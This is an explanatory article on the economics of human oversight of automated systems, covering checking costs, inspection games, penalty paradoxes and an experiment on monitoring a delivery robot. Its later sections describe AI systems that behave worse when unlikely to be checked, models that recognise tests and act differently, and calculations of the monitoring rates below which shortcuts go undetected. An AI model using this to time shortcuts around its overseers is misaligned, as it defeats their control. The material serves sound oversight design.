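# Human oversight as a costly task: what decides whether people check automated systems

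## What it costs to check an automated system

Human oversight of automated systems means keeping a person responsible for noticing and stopping the errors of a machine that otherwise works on its own. The machine may be an autopilot, the control computer of a chemical plant, a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, or an AI agent that carries out a long task in many steps. Regulators rely on human oversight as much as engineers do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for it in high-risk AI systems, to address risks that remain despite technical safeguards. But overseeing takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else, often paid work. Whether and how often they check the system depends a good deal on how much they give up by checking.

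The supervisor is the person who oversees the automated system. A check means examining what the system plans, does or has produced, closely enough that the supervisor could find an error. Clicking "approve" on an unread page is not a check, and neither is staring at a display while thinking about something else. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives an industrial example. A classic way to make operators pay attention to a steady process is to have them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

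### From operating to supervising

People supervised automated systems before modern AI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including machines that could do part of the work alone. Engineers call the human's role supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a role in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which the computer then pursues automatically. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes in emergencies and learns from experience. One station may coordinate many automatic subsystems, so the others run unwatched while the supervisor attends to one.

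Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculated how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the highest payoff, assuming that each look leads to the best available resetting of the controls. The method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, values information before anyone has gathered it. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested people on a task of this type. Participants had to predict a randomly wandering signal, and their score combined a penalty for taking samples with the squared error of their settings. They tended to sample too often, avoiding long intervals even where the optimal strategy called for them, whereas the usual worry is that supervisors check too rarely. The result may not apply to machines that are nearly always right, because the signal in this experiment wandered constantly.

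Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about automated systems that are nearly always right, mostly in process plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it isn't, to call someone more experienced or take over. The irony is that the company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it does the job well. When a computer weighs more variables than any person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable on some broader view.

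She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. This is the high end of the effort that checking can require. If the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, checking takes about as much work as doing the job by hand, so the automation saves the supervisor no labour.

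### Not looking, not finding, not acting

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into two activities. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour and output against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on the findings by correcting an output, halting a process, or passing a case to someone with more authority. One of their examples is a radiologist who can overrule an AI tool that analyses head scans for acute bleeding.

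If the tool misses a bleed and the report goes out unchanged, the radiologist may never have opened the scan, or may have studied it and seen nothing. The radiologist may also have seen or suspected the bleed but let the report stand because overruling the tool meant a long call to a senior colleague while other patients waited. The hospital's files may look identical in all these cases, with the radiologist's signature under the machine's report.

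These failures need very different remedies, however. A radiologist who does not open scans needs time to open them, or a reason to. For a radiologist who looks but misses the problem, the remedy depends on which of Gaube and colleagues' three preconditions for successful monitoring is missing: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. A check done in good faith fails if any one of these is missing. When the radiologist finds the bleed and does nothing, the obstacle is either a limited ability to act (authority, skill, willingness) or the downsides of acting, which Gaube and colleagues say include effort, economic consequences and damage to reputation. A hospital that misidentifies the failure will waste money on the wrong remedy, such as a clearer display for radiologists who never look at it.

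In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on moral philosophy to argue that an effective overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, lacks the required causal power.

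The condition of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' account shows how hard it can be to tell a failure to check from a check that missed the error. They imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. If that person misses an error, the definition above counts them as having checked only if they were attending closely enough to be able to find it. A colleague across the room cannot see how closely they were attending, and a count of missed errors does not show it either.

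Even supervisors who sincerely want to prevent harm may have to decide how much a check is worth, because they may have other work that is just as important. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly rather than examining them critically. Under such targets, the time a careful supervisor spends on each check counts against them.

### When a check pays

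Four quantities are enough for a first answer. The error rate, p, is the probability that a given output or action of the system is wrong. The detection rate, q, is the probability that a check finds an existing error. The loss, L, is the harm from an uncaught error. The full cost of a check, k, is the effort of checking plus the reward the supervisor would have gained from doing something else.

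If the supervisor lets an output through unchecked, the expected harm is p × L. If the supervisor checks it, an error gets past only when it is there and the check misses it, which happens with probability p × (1 − q). The expected harm falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but the supervisor has now spent k. Checking is the better choice when

p × (1 − q) × L + k < p × L,

and subtracting the first term from both sides leaves the basic rule:

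**p × q × L > k.**

The left side is the harm that a check can expect to prevent. The right side is its price.

A clerk who approves payments that a program has prepared might spend 30 seconds checking each one. If the clerk could earn $36 an hour doing other work, each check costs $0.30 in time. This example counts only time; an unpleasant or tiring check would cost more. The clerk catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error does $50 of damage. If the program gets 2% of payments wrong, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80 of expected damage, which is more than it costs. If the program gets 0.5% wrong, the same check prevents only $0.20, so the clerk should let the payments through unchecked, even though each remaining error still does $50 of damage.

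Checking breaks even when p = k / (q × L), which here is 0.75%, or about one bad payment in 133. On these numbers, skipping the check is the right decision for everyone when the rate is lower, so it is a mistake to treat every unchecked output as negligence. Complacency means checking less often than good monitoring requires, so even that charge depends on somebody having stated what good monitoring would be.

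The detection rate matters as much as the error rate, because a poor check takes the same 30 seconds as a good one. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If the clerk's detection rate q falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over an afternoon, a check at the 2% error rate is worth $0.20, which is less than it costs, and an employer who still requires it gets little more than a signature.

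### When someone else bears the loss

The example so far assumes that the clerk bears the whole loss from an error, but hardly any employee does. After a bad payment, the clerk may get a reprimand or lose part of a bonus, while the firm and its customers absorb the rest. Suppose the clerk bears 10% of the damage, or $5 for each uncaught error. At the 2% error rate, a check is now worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 = $0.08 to the clerk but still costs them $0.30. The clerk is better off skipping the check, even though it is worth making overall because it prevents $0.80 of damage.

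Over a thousand payments, the program makes 20 errors. A clerk who checks every payment catches 16 of them, which prevents $800 of damage but costs the clerk $300 in earnings. A clerk who checks nothing keeps that $300 and pays only $80 more in penalties, ending up $220 ahead. But the total outcome for everyone, including the clerk, is $500 worse.

The clerk's own break-even error rate is 7.5%, ten times the overall one. When the error rate is between 0.75% and 7.5%, a check is worth its cost to the whole group but not to the clerk who has to do it. This is true even if the clerk is diligent and well informed. Training would not remove the problem either, because even if the clerk caught every error in the cases they checked (q = 1), the value of a check to them would rise only from $0.08 to $0.10.

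The same arithmetic can explain why someone finds an error and lets it pass. The basic rule assumes that finding an error averts it at no further cost, but Gaube and colleagues list several costs of intervening. Say that stopping a payment costs the clerk the equivalent of $10 in phone calls, delay and awkward explanations. If the payment would do $50 of damage, stopping it is clearly right, but a clerk who would bear only $5 of that damage loses less by staying silent. A clerk who knows in advance that an error will not be worth reporting also has no reason to look for one, so the cost of intervening can end the checking too. Halving the time a check takes may then make no difference.

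### What has to be true for the rule to hold

The rule is a starting point, and it holds only under conditions that supervisors seldom enjoy in full. Later sections relax them.

The supervisor has to know p, but in practice people learn a system's error rate largely by checking it, so a check can be worth more than the error it might catch. Suppose again that the whole $50 counts, and that the clerk thinks there is a 90% chance that the program gets 0.1% of payments wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 5% wrong. The average is 0.59%, which is below break-even, so a single check does not pay for itself. But if the clerk checks the first hundred payments out of a thousand, and continues only if at least two errors turn up, the result is on average about $130 better than never checking. The hundred checks lose a few dollars, but if the program turns out to be the bad one, nearly every later check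 is worth $2.00 and costs $0.30. Sheridan's 1970 analysis rests on this kind of reasoning. It also shows why it is risky to stop checking altogether, since the supervisor then loses the main way of discovering that the system has got worse.

The rule also treats cases as independent, so that an error in one payment carries no information about the next, but real faults tend to cluster. Gaube and colleagues mention model drift, the gradual decline of a system as its circumstances move away from those it was built for. When drift sets in, an error in one case suggests that nearby cases may be wrong too. Bainbridge described a worse version in process plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until the process is beyond control. Independence also matters for q. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% only if their misses are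 independent. If both supervisors rely on the same misleading display, the second check may add almost nothing.

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, sometimes override correct outputs. Where this happens often, the expected harm from these false alarms should be counted as a cost along with k.

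The most important condition is that p must stay the same whether or not anyone is checking. An ordinary payment program meets this condition because its error rate doesn't depend on how often the clerk checks it. A human bookkeeper might not, and neither might a system whose plans depend on how likely someone is to examine them. In those situations, p depends partly on the monitoring rate, the share of cases the supervisor checks, so the clerk cannot simply look up an error rate and compare $0.80 with $0.30.

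## Checking a system that responds to being watched

A bookkeeper could save an hour by not matching the accounts against the bank statements. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how often the supervisor checks, and whether checking is worth the supervisor's time depends on how often the bookkeeper skips the work. Economists and political scientists model such situations as an inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to spend resources on checking.

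### The inspection game

The bookkeeper either does the work properly or cuts corners. Cutting corners gains the bookkeeper g if nobody checks and brings a penalty of F if the supervisor does. Each check costs the supervisor k. If the bookkeeper cuts corners and nobody checks, the supervisor loses L. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a check always finds the violation (q = 1) in time to prevent the loss, and that g = 4, F = 16, k = 1 and L = 10.

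| | Supervisor checks | Supervisor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper cuts corners | bookkeeper −16, supervisor −1 | bookkeeper +4, supervisor −10 |
| Bookkeeper complies | bookkeeper 0, supervisor −1 | bookkeeper 0, supervisor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the supervisor and the bookkeeper is stable. If the supervisor always checks, the bookkeeper complies, and the supervisor spends resources on checks that find nothing. If the supervisor then stops, the bookkeeper starts cutting corners, and checking becomes worthwhile again. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares the game to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way, and whichever of them becomes predictable loses.

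The stable outcome is one in which both behave unpredictably, at rates that leave neither of them anything to gain by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Let c be the probability that the supervisor checks. Cutting corners then brings the bookkeeper (1 − c) × g − c × F on average, while complying brings nothing. If the average is above zero the bookkeeper will always cut corners, and if it is below zero they never will. They mix only when it is exactly zero, which gives

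**c = g / (g + F).**

Now let v be the probability of a violation. Checking costs the supervisor k for certain, and not checking costs v × L on average. The supervisor mixes only when these are equal, so

**v = k / L.**

With the numbers above, the supervisor checks 4/20 = 20% of the time and the bookkeeper cuts corners 1/10 = 10% of the time.

In these formulas, how often the supervisor checks depends only on what the bookkeeper stands to gain and lose, and how often the bookkeeper cuts corners depends only on the supervisor's payoffs. The violation rate, k/L, is the break-even error rate from the basic rule with q set to 1. Violations settle at this rate because the supervisor would stop checking if it were lower and check everything if it were higher.

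Weaker checks raise both the checking rate and the violation rate. If a check finds only 80% of violations, the supervisor has to check 25% of the time, and violations rise to 12.5%. If the supervisor bears only half the loss, violations double to 20%, but the checking rate doesn't change. A supervisor who bears less than a tenth of the loss never checks, because letting even a certain violation through would leave them better off than checking.

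### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

Suppose the firm finds a 10% violation rate too high and raises the penalty from 16 to 36. If the supervisor went on checking 20% of the time, cutting corners would now bring the bookkeeper 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 36 = −4 on average, and the bookkeeper would stop. But the supervisor would then find no violations and would check less often. In the new equilibrium, the supervisor checks 4/40 = 10% of the time, half as often as before, and the violation rate is still 10% because neither k nor L has changed.

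Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police and arrived at the paradox of penalties. The paradox contradicts Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, in which a rational offender faces a given chance of detection and a heavier punishment makes the crime less attractive. Rauhut and Junker point out that the chance of detection instead depends on the decisions of police officers and prosecutors, who have costs of their own.

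The paradox depends on the payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components, rebuilt the game from empirical findings, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending. This could happen if the supervisor receives the fine, because the violation rate stays at k/L only when the penalty leaves the supervisor's own payoffs unchanged. If the supervisor keeps the penalty of 16, catching a violation is worth 26 to them instead of 10, and the violation rate falls from 10% to 1/26, or about 4%. Raising the penalty to 36 lowers the rate further, to about 2%.

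Rewards for good behaviour can backfire for the same reason. Suppose the supervisor must pay a bonus of 2 to any bookkeeper whom a check finds complying. Checking honest people then becomes expensive, so the lowest violation rate at which the supervisor is still willing to check rises to 25%. Nosenzo and colleagues note in *Encouraging compliance* (2014) that standard theory predicts fines deter non-compliance in the inspection game, while bonuses for compliance encourage non-compliance. In their experiment, fines did deter non-compliance.

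The equilibrium can emerge without anyone calculating it. This weakens another objection, that people do not reason this way because a bookkeeper would have to know the supervisor's costs and set their own behaviour at exactly the point where the supervisor is indifferent. Rauhut and Junker simulated thieves and inspectors who knew nothing of their opponents' payoffs and reacted only to how often they had met theft or inspection so far. The rates of theft and inspection swung widely but averaged out at the equilibrium. When the researchers added random error to the agents' decisions, however, heavier punishment began to reduce theft. The paradox requires supervisors to cut back their checking fully when violations fall, and if they cut back too little, some of the deterrence remains.

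### Committing to a monitoring rate

A supervisor could also deliberately refuse to cut back on monitoring. So far both parties have chosen at the same time, but now the supervisor announces a monitoring rate of 21% in advance and cannot depart from it. Cutting corners then brings the bookkeeper 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.20 on average. This small loss is enough to make complying the better choice every time.

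In the mixed equilibrium, the supervisor loses an average of 1 per case, either on the check itself or in expected losses from not checking. With a binding rate of 21%, the supervisor loses 0.21 per case on checks and suffers no violations, so commitment cuts the loss by about four fifths. Commitment also makes penalties useful again. With F = 36, a rate of 11% is enough, and the supervisor's loss falls to 0.11 per case, whereas without commitment it would have stayed at 1.

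The promise to check is hard to keep. Once the bookkeeper complies every time, each check costs 1 and finds nothing, so a supervisor who skips this month's checks saves money without any visible harm, and the same is true next month. If the bookkeeper notices, or works out what a sensible supervisor would do, the reason to comply disappears and violations return. A supervisor who decides case by case whether a check is worth it will therefore undo a policy that is worth having. To prevent this, the firm has to take that decision away from the supervisor, for instance by drawing the cases by lot and having a third person confirm that the checks took place.

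Paying the supervisor for each violation they catch is a less promising way to keep them checking at the required rate. If the checks deter violations, there are none to catch and the payments stop. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) analyses an authority that leaves monitoring to an agent. In its model, heavier punishment can undermine deterrence because it lowers the highest monitoring rate the authority can get from the agent.

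Commitment also fails if the supervised party does not know the rate. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested how well people infer it. They put 675 participants into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member had chosen the chance of detection from five levels between 25% and 85%, with higher levels costing more. The potential taker knew the penalty for being caught but not the chance of detection. Before deciding whether to take the points, potential takers estimated that chance for every possible penalty and earned money for correct estimates.

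On average, their estimates of detection hardly changed with the penalty. About a third expected more detection where the penalty was higher, a third expected less, and the rest expected no difference or showed no pattern. They took less often when the penalty was high because they could see it. A supervisor who quietly doubles the monitoring rate may catch more violations but may not deter any until people find out.

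### Inspectors in the laboratory

In the equilibrium, how often supervisors check depends on the other party's payoffs, not on their own. If checking becomes easier, violations should fall, but supervisors should check just as often as before. Experimenters have tested this odd prediction.

Rauhut and Junker ran an inspection game with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a quiz. Half of the participants could then steal from one another, while each of the others could pay to inspect one potential thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and brought the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. Caught thieves kept the 5 points but paid a penalty of 6 in one condition and 25 in the other, so F in the notation above was 1 or 20. Everyone played 15 rounds under each penalty. The low penalty came first in one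 of the two experiments and second in the other.

In the table, the observed ranges cover the middle half of the 15 round averages, with the low-penalty-first experiment given first.

| | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56%; 54–64% | 50% | 54–66%; 64–72% |
| Penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40%; 42–56% | 50% | 33–46%; 44–52% |

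The inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but they cut back much less than predicted, so the higher penalty deterred theft. With a penalty of 6 and inspections about half the time, a thief gained 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points per theft on average. With a penalty of 25 and inspections 40% of the time, a thief lost 5 points on average. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Their simulations matched the data best when about half the weight in each decision was random.

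The design gives two reasons for some caution. People played only fifteen rounds, which left them little time to learn, whereas the simulated agents played a thousand. The predicted theft rate of 50% is also what people would produce if they decided by coin toss, so a rate near 50% would have been weak evidence for the theory.

This experiment held the inspectors' own costs and rewards fixed. Rauhut (2015) varied them in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, with 200 participants playing citizens who could steal and inspectors who could pay to catch them. When the incentives to inspect became stronger, theft fell, as the equilibrium predicts. But the inspectors also responded to their own payoffs by inspecting more, which the equilibrium rules out.

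In *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, Dorris and Glimcher (2004), neuroscientists interested in how the brain values choices, varied the cost of inspection in a game between an employer and an employee. The employee could take a guaranteed reward or a risky option that paid double if the employer did not inspect and nothing if the employer did. Across blocks of 150 trials, the employer's cost of inspecting ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. In equilibrium, the employee should take the risk with a probability equal to that cost (10% of the time when it is 0.1, 90% when it is 0.9), and the employer should inspect half the time whatever the cost.

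The employees did take the risk more often when inspection was expensive, though not in exact proportion. The paper shows the human employers' behaviour in only one example session. In that session, the employer inspected close to 50% of the time at costs of 0.3 and 0.5, but less often at 0.9. At a cost of 0.9, inspecting pays only if the employee takes the risk more than 90% of the time, and this employee took it less often than that. One session is weak evidence, but it agrees with Rauhut's result that people skip an expensive check when the other side doesn't misbehave often enough to justify it.

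When inspection was cheap, the employees took the risk more often than predicted. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that the employees may have been gathering information, because an employee who always chooses the certain reward never learns how often the employer inspects. The employer has a similar problem. For most of their experiments, the researchers replaced the human employer with a program that updated its estimate of the employee's behaviour only after an inspection. They had to give the program an extra reward for trying the option it had neglected, or it could have stopped inspecting permanently.

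The monitors in the experiment by Friehe and colleagues departed from the paradox by choosing more detection at higher penalties, whereas a supervisor trying to save money would have chosen less. They did this only when a participant had deliberately set the penalty, not when a computer had drawn it at random. The result rests on few cases at the top of the scale, since only 27 of the 151 groups with a deliberately chosen penalty had one of the two highest. The monitors earned no money from a detection, so they had some motive other than pay for any checking beyond the cheapest level, perhaps a wish to protect the donation or to back up a colleague's decision.

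So human inspectors do respond to their own costs, and a supervisor's k matters more in practice than the equilibrium suggests. Lowering k should reduce violations in either case, in the equilibrium because k/L falls and in the laboratory partly because people check more. The numbers are harder to apply to the supervision of machines. People in these games stole or took the risk in a large share of rounds, so inspectors often caught a violation, while someone watching a system that misbehaves once in a thousand cases almost never does.

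### Does an AI system respond to being watched?

If a program's error rate is fixed, checks can catch its errors but not deter them, which changes how many checks the supervisor needs.

Suppose a supervisor checks a random 26% of 1,000 payments, with a detection rate of 80%. That is just above the 25% needed to deter the bookkeeper at that detection rate. If the bookkeeper knows about the checks, he or she commits no deliberate violations, even in the 740 cases that nobody checks. If a program with a 2% error rate prepares the payments instead, it makes 20 errors, and the supervisor catches about four and misses the other 16.

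The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A supervisor who assumes that a strategic system has a fixed error rate will see hundreds of clean cases, estimate that p is close to zero, and conclude from the basic rule that checking is no longer worthwhile. But the cases were clean because the supervisor was checking, so violations will begin when the checking stops.

An AI system might learn during training to respond to checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as an inspection game between a solver AI, which produces answers, and an auditor AI, which decides whether to flag them for closer examination. They say an AI has an incentive towards a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the AI reasons about rewards. In the game, ordinary training gives the solver some extra reward, corresponding to g, for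 persuasive but wrong answers.

As in the earlier equilibrium, the auditor checks less when there is a larger gap between the solver's reward for a good answer and its punishment for a bad one that gets caught. The share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, which here include a penalty for flagging a correct answer. With k = 1 and L = 10 as before, a false-alarm penalty of 2 would raise the share of bad answers from 10% to 25%. Gradual training generally does not settle into this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. They report that this reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The experiment shows that auditing during training can change what a model learns to do, but it does not show whether the finished model would behave worse if its users then checked it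 less.

A system responds to being watched only if its behaviour in use depends on how likely a check seems to it. Researchers have found that some current models can recognise when they are probably being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do, but a supervisor cannot infer from this how their behaviour would change with the monitoring rate.

A supervisor can test whether a system responds to being watched by giving it some cases with signs that a check is likely and others with signs that a check is unlikely, then checking them all. Equal error rates in the two groups suggest that checks matter only for catching errors. A higher rate in the apparently unwatched cases means that the supervisor is in something like the inspection game. The test works only if the system cannot tell that the apparently unwatched cases are part of it.

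Even for a system that does respond to being watched, F may be unclear. A bookkeeper who fails a check can lose a bonus or a job. If the supervisor only blocks a deployed AI system's plan when it fails a check, the system loses just the gain from that plan. F is then zero, and the formula for c gives 4/4, or 100%, so on these payoffs only checking every plan removes the reason to cut corners. A lower monitoring rate can deter only if failing a check leaves the system worse off, by its own measure, than the safe plan would have. The robot in the next section's experiment has such a measure built in, so the researchers could calculate its trust boundary, the lowest monitoring rates at which it still prefers the safe plan.

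## An experiment on watching a robot or earning money elsewhere

The robot in this experiment has to bring an office employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It can carry both on one tray, or deliver the coffee first and go back along a corridor for the parcel. Some supervisors would call the single trip unsafe because the coffee might spill and ruin the parcel. In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) turned this errand into a game and calculated how often a supervisor has to look. They then asked 32 people to divide an hour between watching the robot and doing paid work.

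The researchers, all at Arizona State University when they did the work, give reasons other than laziness why the robot takes the easier plan whenever it expects not to be caught. It does not know exactly what its supervisor considers safe, and it may have other supervisors to serve or belong to a company that rents it out. They also assume that the robot carries out the plan it has shown. If it ran a different one, reading the plan would be useless.

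### What each choice costs

The supervisor can read the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. A supervisor who looks always spots an unsafe plan and stops it. The safe plan costs the robot 17.80 units (3.80 to work out and 14 to carry out), while the risky plan costs 13.54 (3.54 and 10). If the supervisor stops the risky plan, a penalty of 20 for failing to deliver is added to the robot's costs so far.

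The table gives the payoffs when the supervisor is strict and considers the single trip unsafe.

| | Supervisor reads the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chooses the risky plan | robot −23.54, supervisor −1.835 | robot −26.54, supervisor −9.50 | robot −13.54, supervisor −20 |
| Robot chooses the safe plan | robot −17.80, supervisor −0.95 | robot −17.80, supervisor −8 | robot −17.80, supervisor 0 |

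In the example, one of the two possible supervisors is strict and the other is tolerant. The tolerant one would let the risky plan run, so the plan would cost the robot 13.54 whether or not anyone looked.

The robot's costs of carrying out the plans come from a standard planning program, but the researchers chose other numbers by judgement. They set the penalty at twice the cost of carrying out the risky plan. They made the supervisor's cost of reading a plan proportional to the time a computer needed to produce it, which was 0.177 seconds for the risky plan and 0.19 for the safe one. They reasoned that a plan that takes longer to make also takes longer to examine, but a computer's planning time is a poor guide to how long a person needs to read the plan. The payoffs illustrate the method and do not measure costs in a real office.

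### Why no fixed choice is stable

Like the inspection game, this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning that no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the robot always chooses the safe plan, a strict supervisor saves 0.95 per delivery by not looking. But if the supervisor never looks, the robot saves 4.26 by switching to the risky plan.

With a tolerant supervisor, the robot takes the risky plan and the supervisor doesn't look, and this outcome is stable. Sengupta and colleagues show that, before the supervisor's type is known, not looking is a stable choice when nearly all possible supervisors would accept the risky plan. With their payoffs, the share has to be above about 95%. They consider such cases highly unrealistic, because the risky plan would then hardly differ from the safe one.

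The game with a strict supervisor has a mixed equilibrium, in which the supervisor reads about 43% of the plans and the robot chooses the risky plan about 5% of the time. The researchers reject this solution because a robot that sometimes chooses an unsafe plan cannot guarantee safety to every supervisor. With their payoffs, about three deliveries in a hundred would be unsafe and go unstopped. That might be acceptable if the only harm is a wet parcel, but not if the machine could injure someone. A supervisor who can commit to reading slightly more than 43% of the plans does not have to accept any risky ones.

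### Deriving the trust boundary

The researchers therefore look for the monitoring rates at which the safe plan is always the cheaper one for the robot. Let q_N be the probability that the supervisor does not look at all, and q_E the probability that the supervisor watches the execution. (Neither has anything to do with the detection rate q.) The supervisor reads the plan with the remaining probability, 1 − q_E − q_N. The robot prefers the safe plan when the risky one costs more on average:

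23.54 × (1 − q_E − q_N) + 26.54 × q_E + 13.54 × q_N > 17.80.

Multiplying out the left side gives 23.54 + 3·q_E − 10·q_N, so the condition becomes

**10·q_N − 3·q_E − 5.74 < 0.**

The trust boundary is the line where the left side equals zero. A supervisor who only reads plans has q_E = 0, so q_N must be below 0.574. Reading just over 42.6% of the plans is therefore enough, if the robot cannot predict which ones. A supervisor who only watches the execution must watch just under 32.8% of deliveries, a lower rate because the robot loses more when someone stops it halfway.

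The inspection game formula, c = g / (g + F), gives the same results. The shortcut saves the robot g = 4.26. If the supervisor catches the shortcut, the robot ends up worse off than with the safe plan by F = 5.74 when the supervisor reads plans and by F = 8.74 when the supervisor watches.

But the lower monitoring rate costs the supervisor more. Watching 32.8% of deliveries costs an average of 2.62 per delivery, while reading 42.6% of the plans costs 0.40. As the table shows, reading costs less than watching no matter which plan the robot chooses, so a supervisor who can do either has no reason to watch.

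The 43% figure is sensitive to the penalty for failing to deliver. If the penalty were 30 instead of 20, the supervisor would need to read only 21% of the plans, and if it were 15, 85%. Below 14.26, even reading every plan would not be enough, because the robot would lose less by being stopped than by carrying out the safe plan.

The amount of checking needed to deter the robot also depends on what it believes about its supervisor. The researchers calculate the boundary for a strict supervisor, although the robot in their model does not know which kind it has. If it considers both kinds equally likely, it expects half the risk of being stopped, and a strict supervisor has to read 85% of the plans to deter it. A strict supervisor who could convince the robot of their strictness would need to do only half as much checking. If the robot thinks the chance of a strict supervisor is below about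 43%, even reading every plan does not deter it, and below about 33%, neither does watching every delivery.

### Thirty-two students and an imaginary hour

The participants, graduate students in engineering, played a student in a robotics department who had to monitor the robot for an hour but could spend some of that time grading exam papers for pay. To keep the task simple, the researchers combined reading the plan and watching the execution into a single option, monitoring the robot. They thought people would struggle to choose a probability, so participants instead chose how many minutes to spend on monitoring and on grading.

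Participants saw on screen their payoffs for monitoring and for grading under each of the robot's plans, along with a notice that the robot might take the cheaper, riskier plan depending on how much of the hour they spent monitoring. Each participant did five trials and learned their total reward after each one. The robot did not adapt to their choices in earlier trials.

According to the researchers, the best choice was to monitor for 0.327 of the hour, or 19.62 minutes, and grade for the rest. *To Monitor Or Not* does not explain why this differs from 43%. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019), a retitled version of the paper revised in 2022, attributes the number to the trust boundary but does not show the calculation. The number matches the rate for a supervisor who only watches the execution (4.26/13 = 0.3277)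 and probably comes from it. If so, the experiment's benchmark is the option with the higher cost to the supervisor in the model.

The experiment also treats the share of the hour a supervisor spends watching as if it were the probability that they check any given delivery. In the model, occasional checks deter the robot because it cannot predict which deliveries the supervisor will check. Someone who watches for the first 20 minutes and then leaves is easier to predict, and a robot that notices the pattern can take shortcuts only in the remaining 40.

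In the first trial, five participants chose close to the optimum. Another 18 played it safe, monitoring for longer than they needed to and earning less from grading. The remaining nine spent more time grading but ended up with less money because the robot took the risky plan and failed. Too much monitoring was therefore twice as common as too little, and Sheridan and Rouse's participants also tended to sample too often.

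Over the next trials, participants stopped spending the whole hour on either monitoring or grading. In the last two trials, few monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than about three quarters. Sengupta and colleagues originally described these choices as clustered around the optimum, but the abstract for their workshop version, *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (2021), calls the strategies sub-optimal. The 2022 revision reports that choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum of 0.327 (p = 0.0052). "Sub-optimal" fits the range better, since someone who monitors for 40 minutes is spending twice as long as necessary.

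Participants also differed in how they experimented. Five reduced their monitoring cautiously and stayed on the safe side of the boundary. Fifteen others earned a high average reward but changed their strategies a lot, and sometimes monitored so little that the robot took the risky plan and they lost heavily. Someone who does not calculate the boundary can find it only by crossing it at least once, which could cause a real accident outside a laboratory.

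The study shows how people divided their time under one set of payoffs, and that many of them changed their minds after seeing the results. It does not measure how the grading pay affected monitoring, because everyone faced the same payoffs.

The stakes were low too. Most participants finished all five imaginary hours within five minutes, and none took longer than 12. The researchers caution that people may have taken risks because they had no real money or reputation to lose. But the screen also gave participants information that real supervisors seldom have. Only five of the 32 came close to the optimum on their first attempt even though they could see their payoffs, so people with less information may well do worse.

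### Would people follow a schedule?

The researchers asked participants how they had chosen their strategies and whether they would follow an optimal one if software provided it. Most of the 30 who answered the first question recognised that monitoring less could make the robot behave unsafely. Twelve described the task as an optimisation problem, while the others mostly used trial and error.

Of the 31 who answered the second question, 24 said yes, expecting the software to be fast and to maximise their reward. Three would use it to check their own judgement, as long as they did not have to obey it. One would use it only for large problems, and another only if the developer had a strong background in mathematics. Of the remaining two, one answered no and the other maybe, without giving reasons. However, the program was hypothetical, so answering yes did not commit anyone to using it, and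 the question did not mention that the program might be wrong.

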